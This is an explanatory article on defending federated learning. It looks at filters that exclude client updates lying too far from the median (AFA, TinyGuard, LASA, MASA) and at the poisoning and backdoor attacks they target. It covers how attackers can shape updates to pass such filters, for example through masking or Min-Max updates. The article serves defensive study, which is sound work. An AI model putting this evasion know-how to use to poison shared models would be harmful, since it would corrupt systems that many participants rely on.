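# Filtering outlying client updates by median and standard deviation in federated learning

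## Federated training and how a server scores client updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the change to a central server, which combines the changes from all clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, since photos and typed text are good training data but often too private to copy to a data centre. By 2019, Google was using the method for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for recognising the phrase "Hey Siri", according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

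The server cannot verify much of what clients send. One common defence computes a numerical score for each client's update in every round of training and excludes clients whose scores lie too many standard deviations from the median. Some researchers find that this removes most harmful updates. Others argue that attackers can do damage without sending updates that look unusual, or that the filter excludes honest clients whose data are rare.

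### One round of federated averaging

Avent and colleagues break a typical round into five steps. The server selects some of the available clients and sends them the current model. Each selected client trains the model on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters a little at a time to reduce its error. The server then combines the results and uses them to update the shared model. Training on phones typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. When the clients are organisations, there are usually between 2 and 100 of them, and most take part in every round.

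Aggregation is the combining step. The rule that McMahan and colleagues proposed, federated averaging or FedAvg, is a weighted mean. Let $w_t$ stand for the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $w_{t+1}^k$ for the parameters after client $k$ has trained, $n_k$ for the number of examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ for the total over the selected clients. The next model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

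A client with twice as much data gets twice the weight in the average. The client's update is the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, so the same rule can be written as $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k$. Averaging models and averaging updates are therefore equivalent, and papers on defences use both. The shared starting point $w_t$ matters. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks, the result was poor if the networks had started from different random parameters, but better than either network if they had started from the same ones.

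A single extreme value can greatly distort a mean. Suppose five clients hold equal amounts of data and their updates to one parameter are 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.08. The mean is 0.10. If the fifth client sends −10 instead, the mean becomes −1.92, and the parameter moves far in the wrong direction even though the other four clients were right. A client that knows the other updates can also set the mean to a value it chooses. To make it exactly −1, for example, the fifth client sends −5.42. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally that under any rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights, a single client can make the result equal any vector it likes.

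Even crude interference can ruin a model trained by plain averaging. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019) trained a network with ten clients on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Three of the clients added large random noise to the model instead of training it. With plain averaging, the resulting model got 90% of the test digits wrong, the same as random guessing, compared with 2.6% when all ten clients were honest.

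### What the server sees, and what can go wrong

In the basic scheme, the server has only the clients' updates and the shared model to work with, as Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023) point out in *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*. It cannot check the labels in a client's dataset or directly observe even a gross bug in how a client prepares its images, such as inverted pixels. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol under which the server can recover only the sum of the updates, so a filter cannot score clients individually.

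Bad updates can come from faulty or malicious clients. A faulty client sends them unintentionally, perhaps because its camera is poor, its user tapped the wrong label, or the network garbled its message. A malicious client is one that an attacker controls. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack aims to change the model's behavior only when a chosen trigger is present; Avent and colleagues give the example of a small visual mark that makes an image classifier label green cars as birds. The attacker can tamper with the client's data and let the usual software compute the update, or write the update directly. Writing it directly gives the attacker at least as much power, because they can write any update that tampered data would produce.

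Much of the literature calls a client "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing, if it may send anything at all, whether because of a fault or an attack. Blanchard and colleagues assume the worst case, in which Byzantine clients know the server's rule and everyone else's updates, and work together.

The harm depends heavily on the kind of client. In the MNIST experiments of Muñoz-González and colleagues with 100 clients, plain averaging had an error of 3.9% when all clients were honest. The error rose to 4.8% when 30 clients trained on noisy images, and to 90.2% when 30 clients relabelled all their training examples as zero. The same relabelling by three clients out of ten raised the error only to 8.5%, so the share of attackers does not determine the harm by itself. The experiments did not include backdoors, which would be hard to detect from test error because a successful backdoor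 does not change ordinary accuracy.

### Turning an update into a score

An update contains as many numbers as the model has parameters, about 1.66 million for the small image network that McMahan and colleagues trained on MNIST. A score reduces all of these to one number, usually by comparing the update $\Delta_k$ with some reference vector $r$ of the same length. One option is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance,

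$$d_k = \lVert \Delta_k - r \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (\Delta_{k,j} - r_j)^2},$$

where $j$ runs over the parameters. Another is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

$$c_k = \frac{\langle \Delta_k, r\rangle}{\lVert \Delta_k\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is a vector's length. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

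Distance depends on both the length and the direction of an update, whereas cosine similarity depends only on its direction. In a model with two parameters and the reference (3, 4), the update (6, 8) is at distance 5 but has a cosine similarity of 1, because it points in the same direction and is twice as long. The update (4, 3) is closer, at distance 1.41, but has a lower cosine similarity of 0.96. If a client multiplies its update by a hundred and the reference stays fixed, the update therefore stands out on distance, but its cosine similarity doesn't change.

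The reference varies between methods. Muñoz-González and colleagues compare each client's model with the weighted average of all the clients' models by cosine similarity, and note that other measures would also work. *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) covers networks with no server, where participants exchange models with their neighbours. It scores each model by its cosine distance, $1 - c_k$, from the median of the models received. Yaldiz and colleagues compare each client's update with the current shared model, using only the network's last layer.

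These choices affect which scores look suspicious. A harmful client can have high similarity to the average, although one would expect it to be low. If a faulty client sends enormous values, it pulls the average towards itself, and Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that its similarity will then be close to 1 while the honest clients score lower. With the shared model as reference, Yaldiz and colleagues found that honest updates became less similar to it as training went on, and that similarity jumped when an untargeted attack began. Their method therefore excludes clients with unusually high scores.

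### Centre and spread

To call a score unusual, the server needs a measure of where the scores are centred and a measure of how widely they spread. The mean of $n$ numbers is their sum divided by $n$. The median is the middle number after sorting, or the mean of the middle two if $n$ is even. The standard deviation, written $s$, measures spread around the mean $\bar{x}$:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}{n-1}} .$$

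The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures spread around the median. It is the median of the numbers' absolute distances from their median. For normally distributed data, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation, and many definitions include that factor.

In *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) illustrate the difference with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. They then suppose that someone wrote down the fourth as 63.1.

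| | Correct list | List with 63.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.29 | 17.65 |
| Median | 6.28 | 6.28 |
| Standard deviation | 0.035 | 25.41 |
| MAD | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| MAD × 1.4826 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

In the correct list, the distances from the median of 6.28 are 0.01, 0.06, 0.03, 0.03 and 0, so their median, the MAD, is 0.03. The slip changes one 0.03 to 56.82, but the MAD is still 0.03. The standard deviation squares that distance and grows about 700-fold.

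Statisticians express this resistance as a breakdown value, the smallest share of the data that has to change before an estimate can go arbitrarily far wrong. It is about one half for the median and the MAD, whereas changing a single value is enough for the mean and the standard deviation. A filter that measures distance from the median in standard deviations therefore has a resistant centre but not a resistant spread, so outliers can inflate the standard deviation and escape detection, which is called masking. On clean, normally distributed data, however, the median is a less precise estimate of the centre than the mean.

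### Rules that replace the mean

Other defences change the averaging itself, and three of them are common baselines in experiments on filters. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two of these, which handle each parameter separately.

The coordinate-wise median sets each parameter of the combined update to the median of the clients' values for that parameter. The result may not match any client's update, since its entries can come from different clients.

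For each parameter, the trimmed mean drops an equal fraction of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. The server has to choose a fraction below one half in advance.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, scores each update by summing its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server should tolerate. It then uses only the update with the lowest score.

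A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. Practitioners often prefer it, although Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues first proved it robust only in 2026, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum requires that $n$ exceed $2f + 2$ and that the honest clients' updates be independent draws from one distribution. The second condition often fails in federated learning.

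### Data that differ between clients

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every client's examples amount to a random sample from the same pool. McMahan and colleagues made an IID version of MNIST by shuffling the digit images and giving 600 to each of 100 clients. For a non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit first, so that most clients held only two different digits. With the same training settings, one network needed 18 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on the shuffled data and 173 on the sorted data.

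Avent and colleagues list five ways real clients' data can differ: how common each label is (kangaroos appear mostly in Australian photos), the features (people write the same word with different strokes), what a label looks like (parked cars are snow-covered only in some places), which label people give the same thing, and how much data each client has. Most experiments create only the first kind of difference, by dividing an existing dataset according to its labels.

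Experimenters usually simulate differences between clients' data with the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw each client's mix of classes $q$ from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the population's mix and $\alpha$ is a positive number the experimenter sets. A very large $\alpha$ gives every client nearly the same mix, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero each client ends up with a single class. They divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients. With five clients per round, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% as the data became more skewed, compared with 86% for training on the pooled data.

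An $\alpha$ of 0.5 is common. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses it to represent severe differences between clients, and *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) uses it for medical images. The same value can produce different splits because papers define $\alpha$ differently. Hsu and colleagues multiply it by class shares that sum to one, whereas *Rethinking LoRA* multiplies it by a vector of ones. With ten equally common classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, a class's share of a client's data averages 10%, with a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points under the first convention and about 12 under the second. Yaldiz and colleagues also report a setting of 0.5, but for a different parameter, $q$, which, unlike $\alpha$, makes clients differ more as it rises.

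Such differences affect the scores even when nobody is attacking. Yaldiz and colleagues had ten clients train separately on non-IID MNIST data and measured the cosine similarity between their models layer by layer. The last layer, which produces the labels, was the least similar across clients, and their filter uses this layer to look for attackers.

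## How a median and standard-deviation filter works

Clients' scores differ even when nobody is attacking, so the server needs a rule for deciding when a difference is too large. A median and standard-deviation filter recalculates that limit every round, using only that round's scores.

### The general rule

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the clients' scores in one round, $m$ their median and $s$ their standard deviation. For each client, the server computes

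$$z_i = \frac{x_i - m}{s},$$

the number of standard deviations between the client's score and the median. The value is negative if the score lies below the median. An ordinary z-score has the mean in place of the median. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, call this version the median-based z-score, although Muñoz-González and colleagues had already built a filter on the same quantity in 2019.

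The server also needs a threshold multiplier, $\lambda$. If it keeps every client with $|z_i| \le \lambda$, the accepted range runs from $m - \lambda s$ to $m + \lambda s$. For example, with a median of 0.90, a standard deviation of 0.04 and a multiplier of 2, the range is 0.82 to 0.98. A client with a score of 0.80 has a $z_i$ of −2.5, so the server excludes it and averages the remaining updates. Even a client just inside the range counts in full, whereas some other defences reduce the weight of suspicious clients gradually.

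Dividing by the standard deviation lets one multiplier work for scores on different scales. LASA, proposed by Xu and colleagues, scores each layer of the network separately, and typical scores vary a lot between layers, so a server using fixed limits would have to choose one for every layer. Scores can also drift during training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* that updates get smaller as the model converges, so a fixed limit on length that suits an early round would be too loose later. The drawback of a relative limit is that whether a client passes depends on the other clients' scores as well as its own, so the same score can pass in one round and fail in the next.

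Unlike Krum and the trimmed mean, the filter doesn't need an estimate of how many attackers there are. It can exclude no clients in one round and five in the next.

### One-sided and two-sided cut-offs

The range above is two-sided, so it excludes clients whose scores are too high or too low. A one-sided filter excludes only clients with $z_i > \lambda$, or only those with $z_i < -\lambda$. The better choice depends on what an extreme score means.

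MASA, a defence against backdoor attacks, treats only high scores as suspicious. The server trains each client's model in reverse on a small set of clean examples, so that its error rises, and adds up the error along the way. In *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024) found that this total was much larger for models with a backdoor. MASA therefore keeps every client with $z_i < \lambda$, however low its score.

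With other scores, a value can be suspicious because it is too low or too high. LASA sets a lower and an upper cut-off for both the length of an update and its direction. Even a score that measures agreement with the other clients can be too high. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) describes AlignIns, a two-sided filter that catches an attacker whose update matches the majority's signs perfectly, because honest updates never agree that well.

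A second cut-off excludes more honest clients. If there are no attackers and the honest scores follow a normal distribution, a multiplier of 2 excludes about 2.3% of clients with one cut-off and 4.6% with two. A multiplier of 1 excludes about 16% and 32%, respectively.

Some filters compute two scores for each client and keep its update only if both are within their limits. FedDAB, by Zhang and colleagues, computes a client's average cosine similarity to the other clients' updates. It also checks how often the largest entries of the update have the same sign as the majority's, taking earlier rounds into account. A second score can catch attackers that the first one misses, but it can also reject honest clients that the first would keep. If the two scores were independent and normally distributed, two-sided limits of one standard deviation on each would keep only 47% of honest clients.

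### Adaptive Federated Averaging, step by step

Adaptive Federated Averaging (AFA), the method of Muñoz-González and colleagues, chooses its side from the data and can search several times within one training round. Each search, or pass, works as follows:

1. The server averages the models of all clients still included. It weights each client by its amount of data and by a reputation earned in earlier rounds.
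2. It computes the cosine similarity between each client's model and this average.
3. It computes the mean, median and standard deviation of the similarities.
4. If the mean is below the median, it removes every client whose similarity is below $m - \lambda s$. Otherwise, it removes every client whose similarity is above $m + \lambda s$. In the first pass, $\lambda$ is 2.
5. If it has removed anyone, it raises $\lambda$ by 0.5 and starts again from step 1 with the remaining clients. If not, it stops, and the average becomes the new shared model.

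Step 4 relies on outliers pulling the mean towards themselves but hardly moving the median. A mean below the median suggests that the outliers have low similarity, as noisy clients usually do, while a mean above it suggests high similarity, as when a faulty client's enormous values dominate the average.

For the second case, the server discards clients *below* $m + \lambda s$ according to the paper's text, but *above* that value according to its printed algorithm. The algorithm must be right, because the version in the text would discard nearly all the honest clients.

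Searching one side at a time limits false positives, but it can miss an outlier. Suppose one client has a similarity of 0.60, five have 0.80 and four have 0.90. The mean, 0.82, is above the median, 0.80, so AFA searches the high side. No client is above the cut-off of 0.97, so the procedure stops. Searching the low side, with a cut-off of 0.63, would have removed the client at 0.60.

AFA also assumes that more than half of the clients are good, so the median similarity must lie between the lowest and highest similarities of the good clients. Muñoz-González and colleagues conclude that the median must belong to a good client, which is slightly too strong, since a malicious client can have the middle score.

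The method takes fairly little computation. Each pass compares every client with one average, so the work grows in proportion to the number of clients, whereas Krum compares every pair of clients. With 100 honest clients training on MNIST, Muñoz-González and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds per round for AFA on the server, including the reputation calculations. Plain averaging took 0.03 seconds, the coordinate-wise median 3.68 and Multi-Krum 4.51.

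### An example with ten clients

Suppose that ten clients have these cosine similarities to the average:

0.20, 0.75, 0.88, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.97

The client at 0.20 is malicious. The client at 0.75 is honest but has unusual data, and the other eight are honest and have ordinary data. AFA would recompute the similarities after each removal because the average changes, but this example holds them fixed to make the arithmetic easier to follow. The standard deviations divide by $n$ instead of $n-1$, which changes the figures slightly but not which clients are removed.

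| Pass | Multiplier | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Cut-off | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.835 | 0.915 | 0.219 | below 0.476 | 0.20 (attacker) |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.906 | 0.92 | 0.061 | below 0.769 | 0.75 (honest) |
| 3 | 3 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.027 | above 1.006 | nobody |

In the first pass, the attacker's score is 3.3 standard deviations below the median, so the filter removes the attacker. The honest client at 0.75 is far from the other eight honest clients, but it is only 0.8 standard deviations below the median because the attacker's score has inflated the standard deviation. This effect, in which one outlier hides another, is called masking.

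Removing the attacker reduces the standard deviation from 0.219 to 0.061. The client at 0.75 is now 2.8 standard deviations below the median, which exceeds the new multiplier of 2.5. AFA therefore removes it too, which is a false positive.

In the third pass, the mean equals the median, and AFA searches the high side when the two are tied. The cut-off there is greater than 1, the largest possible cosine similarity, so AFA removes no clients and stops. Searching the low side would have removed no clients either, because none of the remaining similarities is below that side's cut-off of 0.844.

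A single pass would have been better here because it would have excluded the attacker and kept all nine honest clients. But if the client at 0.75 had been a second, subtler attacker, a single pass would have failed to exclude it. The scores are the same in both cases, so the server can't use them to decide whether to search again.

AFA raises the multiplier after each pass to limit false positives. In the example, the honest client is still removed after an increase of 0.5. An increase of 1 would keep it, since its score of 2.8 is less than 3, but would also keep an attacker with the same score. The honest client misses the second cut-off by only 0.02, so recomputing the similarities could have changed the outcome.

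### Using the MAD instead

Besides making repeated passes, a filter can deal with masking by using a measure of spread that a few outliers can't inflate, such as the MAD. The distances of the ten scores from their median of 0.915, in ascending order, are 0.005, 0.005, 0.015, 0.015, 0.025, 0.035, 0.035, 0.055, 0.165 and 0.715. The MAD is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, 0.03. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 0.044, and three of these scaled MADs put the lower cut-off at about 0.78. The filter removes both the attacker and the honest client at 0.75 in a single pass.

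Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *TinyGuard*, use the MAD in a filter meant for servers with little computing power. TinyGuard first reduces each update to a short list of statistics, which they call a fingerprint. It includes:

- three measures of the update's overall size
- each layer's share of that size
- the mean, variance and skewness of the entries
- the proportion of entries close to zero
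- the share of the total that the largest entries account for.

The server takes the median of each statistic across clients to get a typical fingerprint. A client's score $d_i$ is the Euclidean distance between its fingerprint and the typical one. The formula doesn't rescale the statistics first, so those with large values, such as the sum of the entries' absolute values, can dominate the distance.

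TinyGuard then standardises the scores and sets a threshold $\tau$:

$$\tilde{d}_i = \frac{d_i - \mathrm{median}(d)}{\mathrm{MAD}(d)}, \qquad \tau = \mathrm{median}(\tilde{d}) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{MAD}(\tilde{d}) .$$

It excludes every client with $\tilde{d}_i > \tau$ and averages the rest. The threshold is simpler than it looks. Standardised scores always have a median of 0 and a MAD of 1, so $\tau$ is just $\lambda$. The filter therefore excludes a client if

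$$d_i > \mathrm{median}(d) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{MAD}(d) .$$

The cut-off is one-sided because a small distance means a client's fingerprint is close to the typical one. Mahdavi and colleagues usually set $\lambda$ between 2 and 3 and leave out the factor of 1.4826. For normally distributed scores, 2 to 3 unscaled MADs are only about 1.3 to 2 standard deviations, so a given $\lambda$ is stricter than the same multiplier in AFA.

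Because the MAD does not depend on how extreme the outliers are, a large multiplier can still remove very extreme ones. With ten unscaled MADs, the cut-off for the ten clients falls to 0.615, which removes the attacker and keeps the honest client. With the standard deviation, a multiplier of only 4 puts the first cut-off at 0.04, which does not remove the attacker.

The MAD mostly reflects the clients nearest the median. If most clients have similar data, the few with different data have little effect on the MAD and can easily fall outside the range. In the example, the honest client at 0.75 is 3.7 scaled MADs below the median, compared with 0.8 standard deviations in AFA's first pass. If more than half of the scores are identical, the MAD is zero. TinyGuard's first formula then divides by zero, and its simplified form excludes any client even slightly above the median.

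A filter can also work without a chosen multiplier. ArKrum, a variant of Krum from Yang and Imam (2025), *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, takes the distances from one client's update to all the others. It measures the gap between the smallest distance and the median, and discards any distance that exceeds the median by more than that gap. The rule assumes that honest distances spread about equally far on both sides of the median. Even when they do, the largest distance will exceed the cut-off by chance about half the time. Such errors do less harm than in AFA or TinyGuard, because ArKrum uses this step only to improve its estimate of the number of attackers. It then uses Krum's usual comparison of distances to choose which updates to average.

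### Choosing the score

A filter can only catch attacks that change the score it uses. Xu and colleagues showed this by running LASA's two scores separately and together. One score is the length of each layer's update, and the other measures its direction as the share of non-zero entries that are positive. The table shows the resulting accuracy with a quarter of the clients malicious on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's writing. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 84.3%.

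| Score used | Noise attack | Min-Max attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 48.2% | 58.8% |
| Length only | 84.3% | 40.5% |
| Direction only | 68.4% | 84.3% |
| Both | 84.0% | 84.2% |

In the noise attack, malicious clients add large random values to an update. The values make the update longer, but they are positive as often as negative, so the direction score doesn't reliably detect the attack. In the Min-Max attack, malicious clients send a shifted version of the average honest update. Its distance from any honest update is at most the largest distance between two honest updates. The shifted update therefore looks normal in length but has unusual signs.

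Filtering by length made the Min-Max attack more harmful than it was with no filter. This probably happened because the filter removed honest clients whose updates were unusually long or short and kept the attackers, whose updates then made up a larger share of the average. Using both scores solved the problem in this experiment and barely reduced accuracy.

A direction score ignores the length of an update, and limiting that length is another way to make up for this. After filtering, FedDAB shortens every remaining update that is longer than the median length of the remaining updates, so an attacker whose update passes the direction check can't gain influence by making it very long.

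More informative scores tend to require more data and computation. AFA needs only the clients' models, while MASA also needs clean examples that resemble the clients' data. Xu and colleagues gave the server 1% of the original training data in their experiments. The server then has to train every client's model in reverse in every round.

### Choosing the multiplier

A smaller multiplier excludes more attackers but also more honest clients. Xu and colleagues measured both effects for MASA with 20 clients, four of them malicious, on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. They call the figures below, which are averages over three backdoor attacks, true and false positive rates, where a "positive" appears to be a client the filter keeps.

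| Multiplier | Honest clients kept | Malicious clients kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.8% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 | 98.5% | 6.8% |
| 1.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| 2.0 | 99.7% | 95.3% |

Raising the multiplier from 1 to 2 kept the filter from removing about one honest client in a hundred, but it let in almost all the attackers. MASA would therefore have been nearly useless here with a multiplier of 2, which is AFA's starting value. One reason is that four attackers with similarly high scores together raise the standard deviation, so none of them is many standard deviations from the median.

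LASA's results show a similar drop. On FEMNIST, Xu and colleagues tested an attack in which malicious clients choose their updates so that the mean of all updates equals a harmful one. Accuracy was 84.1% with a direction multiplier of 1.5, 77.4% with 2 and 28.3% with 3. Against the noise attack, raising the length multiplier from 2 to 4 reduced accuracy from 84.0% to 69.4%. Stricter settings reduced accuracy little, if at all. With both multipliers at 1, it was about 84% under either attack. But overall accuracy can stay high even when a few honest clients are harmed, because most test examples resemble the majority's data.

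Mahdavi and colleagues found that TinyGuard was much less sensitive to the multiplier. On MNIST, with a fifth of the 50 clients reversing the signs of their updates, accuracy was 67.8%, 69.8% and 68.9% with multipliers of 2.5, 5 and 10, and detection precision stayed at 0.80. Reversing an update's signs doesn't change its size, its variance or its share of near-zero entries, so most of the fingerprint would stay the same unless the attackers also rescaled their updates. The attackers may therefore not have been gross outliers, which would have explained the stable results because gross outliers can't inflate the MAD. Precision is also normally the share of excluded clients that are malicious, so it doesn't account for attackers the filter misses. The result is therefore weak evidence that the multiplier doesn't matter.

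The right multiplier also depends on whether anyone is attacking. In the ten-client example, a single pass with a two-sided multiplier of 1 accepts values between 0.70 and 1.13 and excludes only the attacker. If the attacker leaves, the range shrinks to between 0.86 and 0.98, and the filter excludes the honest client with unusual data. If that client also leaves, the range shrinks to between 0.90 and 0.95, and the filter excludes the clients at 0.88 and 0.97, whose data are ordinary. A multiplier tuned in experiments with many attackers can therefore be far too strict for a system that has none.

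## The case for excluding outliers each round

Supporters of filtering point out that many bad updates are crude. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz and colleagues write that a server's operator doesn't control the clients' devices, and that innocent failures may be more common than attacks, though usually less damaging. A broken client can send an update far larger than any honest one, and an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can do the same on purpose. Under plain averaging, one such update can ruin a round, so a filter that caught only these cases would still prevent the worst outcomes.

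Faults do happen in real systems. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports that one site's labels were wrong when a large group of hospitals trained a shared model to outline brain tumours. *Real-world federated learning in radiology* (2024) describes bad data that came to light only because the model performed worse at particular sites, and someone then had to inspect the data by hand. Neither case was a disaster, and Pati and colleagues found that the wrong labels did not harm the shared model. The evidence that crude updates ruin a shared model comes from simulations.

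A second argument is that exclusion removes a bad client's influence entirely, while some other defences only reduce it. A client can't overcome a weight of zero by sending a longer update, but if the server only cuts its weight to a tenth, it can cancel the cut by sending an update ten times as long, unless the server also limits length.

Leaving out some updates also has little effect on accuracy if the remaining clients hold similar data. *AuditFL* (2026) describes a system that rejects updates that fail validity checks declared in advance. When half of the updates failed, about 25 per round remained, and accuracy stayed within a few tenths of a percentage point of normal training. This fits basic statistics, since halving the number of independent updates increases the random error of their average by only about 41%. But the failures in that experiment were injected, whereas a median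 filter picks out the clients that differ most from the rest, so its mistakes could reduce accuracy more.

The server also doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious, and with suitable scores it needs no clean data of its own. Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, argue that real servers rarely know how many clients will attack or when. Their method, CustodianFL, uses a filter closely related to the median filter. It removes a client's model outright if its distance from the previous shared model is more than $\lambda$ standard deviations above the mean.

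Han and colleagues don't run this filter in every round, though. They object that many defences reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking, and attacks are infrequent. CustodianFL first checks whether any client's model has an unusually low cosine similarity to the last shared model or to the client's own previous one. It applies the filter only if at least one model does.

This first check matters because the filter is strict. With 40% of clients malicious, Han and colleagues tried multipliers from 0.5 to 3 and got the best results at 0.5. At that setting, the filter caught every malicious model and removed no honest ones when attackers sent random models, because the attackers pulled the mean far above the honest scores. Without attackers, it would exclude about 31% of clients if their scores were normally distributed. Han and colleagues prove an upper limit on this false positive rate of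 $e^{-\lambda^2/2}/(\lambda\sqrt{2\pi})$, but at 0.5 the limit is 70%, too high to give much reassurance.

Finally, filters can be cheap. In the timing test described earlier, AFA needed less than a tenth of Multi-Krum's time on the server.

### AFA against crude attacks

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested AFA on the datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Spambase (emails labelled as spam or not). They used 10 or 100 clients, all of which took part in every round, and made 30% of them bad in one of three ways. Random-noise clients added noise with a standard deviation of 20 to every model parameter. Relabelling clients set all their training labels to zero. Noisy-data clients trained normally, but on images with heavy noise or, for Spambase, on emails with 30% of the features flipped.

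The table gives the percentage of test examples that the final model got wrong with ten clients, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

| Dataset and bad clients | Plain averaging | AFA | Multi-Krum | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| MNIST, random noise | 90.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| MNIST, relabelling | 8.5 | 3.0 | 79.0 | 11.6 |
| MNIST, noisy images | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
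| CIFAR-10, none | 30.1 | 31.9 | 53.3 | 32.6 |
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 90.0 | 33.2 | 53.0 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-10, relabelling | 72.8 | 33.1 | 58.3 | 44.0 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | 30.0 | 31.6 | 53.0 | 32.6 |

Random noise made plain averaging useless on both datasets but barely affected AFA. A rough calculation of the first round shows why. The noise from the three bad clients dominates the average, which becomes essentially the sum of three unrelated vectors of equal length. Each bad model then has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, to the average, while the seven honest models have similarities near 0. The mean similarity is 0.17 and the median is close to 0, so AFA looks for outliers above the median. The standard deviation is about 0.26, which puts the bad clients 2.2 standard deviations above the median. AFA's first multiplier is 2, so it narrowly removes all three.

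Relabelling is a harder test because the bad clients run the normal training procedure and send updates of plausible size. AFA's error on MNIST rose only from 2.8% to 3.0%, while Multi-Krum's rose from 4.0% to 79.0%. With 100 clients, Multi-Krum's error under the same attack was only 4.6%. With ten clients, relabelling raised the error of plain averaging from 13.6% to 24.5% on Fashion-MNIST and from 6.1% to 14.1% on Spambase, whereas AFA's stayed near 15% and 7%. Across all 32 combinations of dataset, number of clients and type of bad client, AFA was significantly better than Multi-Krum in 25 and significantly worse in one. Against the coordinate-wise median, the counts were 20 and two.

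AFA also keeps a record of each client. After $g$ accepted and $b$ rejected updates, a client's reputation is

$$p = \frac{3 + g}{6 + g + b},$$

which starts at 0.5. The server multiplies the client's usual weight by this number. A client with ten accepted updates has a reputation of 0.81, and one with five rejected updates has 0.27. Once the record makes it sufficiently likely that the client's true rate of good updates is below one half, the server blocks the client for the rest of training. Muñoz-González and colleagues report that this takes at least five rounds with their settings.

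On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Spambase, AFA eventually blocked every bad client, on average within 14 rounds. On CIFAR-10 it blocked all the random-noise clients and at least 90% of the relabelling clients. Blocking would also have reduced traffic between server and clients by 28.5% in the random-noise experiments.

AFA was weak at detecting clients with noisy CIFAR-10 images, blocking only 20% of them when there were ten clients in total and 2.7% when there were 100. The misses did little harm, since even plain averaging had about the same error with noisy clients as without them (30.0% and 30.1% with ten clients). A supporter of filtering could reasonably argue that these clients weren't worth excluding, but that argument doesn't apply to backdoors, which can succeed without changing ordinary accuracy.

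When all clients were honest, AFA's error was 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points higher than plain averaging's on all four datasets with ten clients, but slightly lower on all four with 100 clients. This is possibly because wrongly excluding one client out of ten loses a larger share of the data than excluding one out of 100. That explanation is hard to check because Muñoz-González and colleagues report how many bad clients AFA blocked but not how many honest ones it excluded.

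The experiments also used equal, random splits of the training data, so the honest clients' data were IID. This makes bad clients easier to spot because honest clients' scores lie close together. It also means that wrongly excluding a client loses little, since the other clients have similar data. The experiments therefore support AFA against crude attacks when clients have similar data, but they don't test it on clients whose data differ.

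### Looking for backdoors in an update's direction

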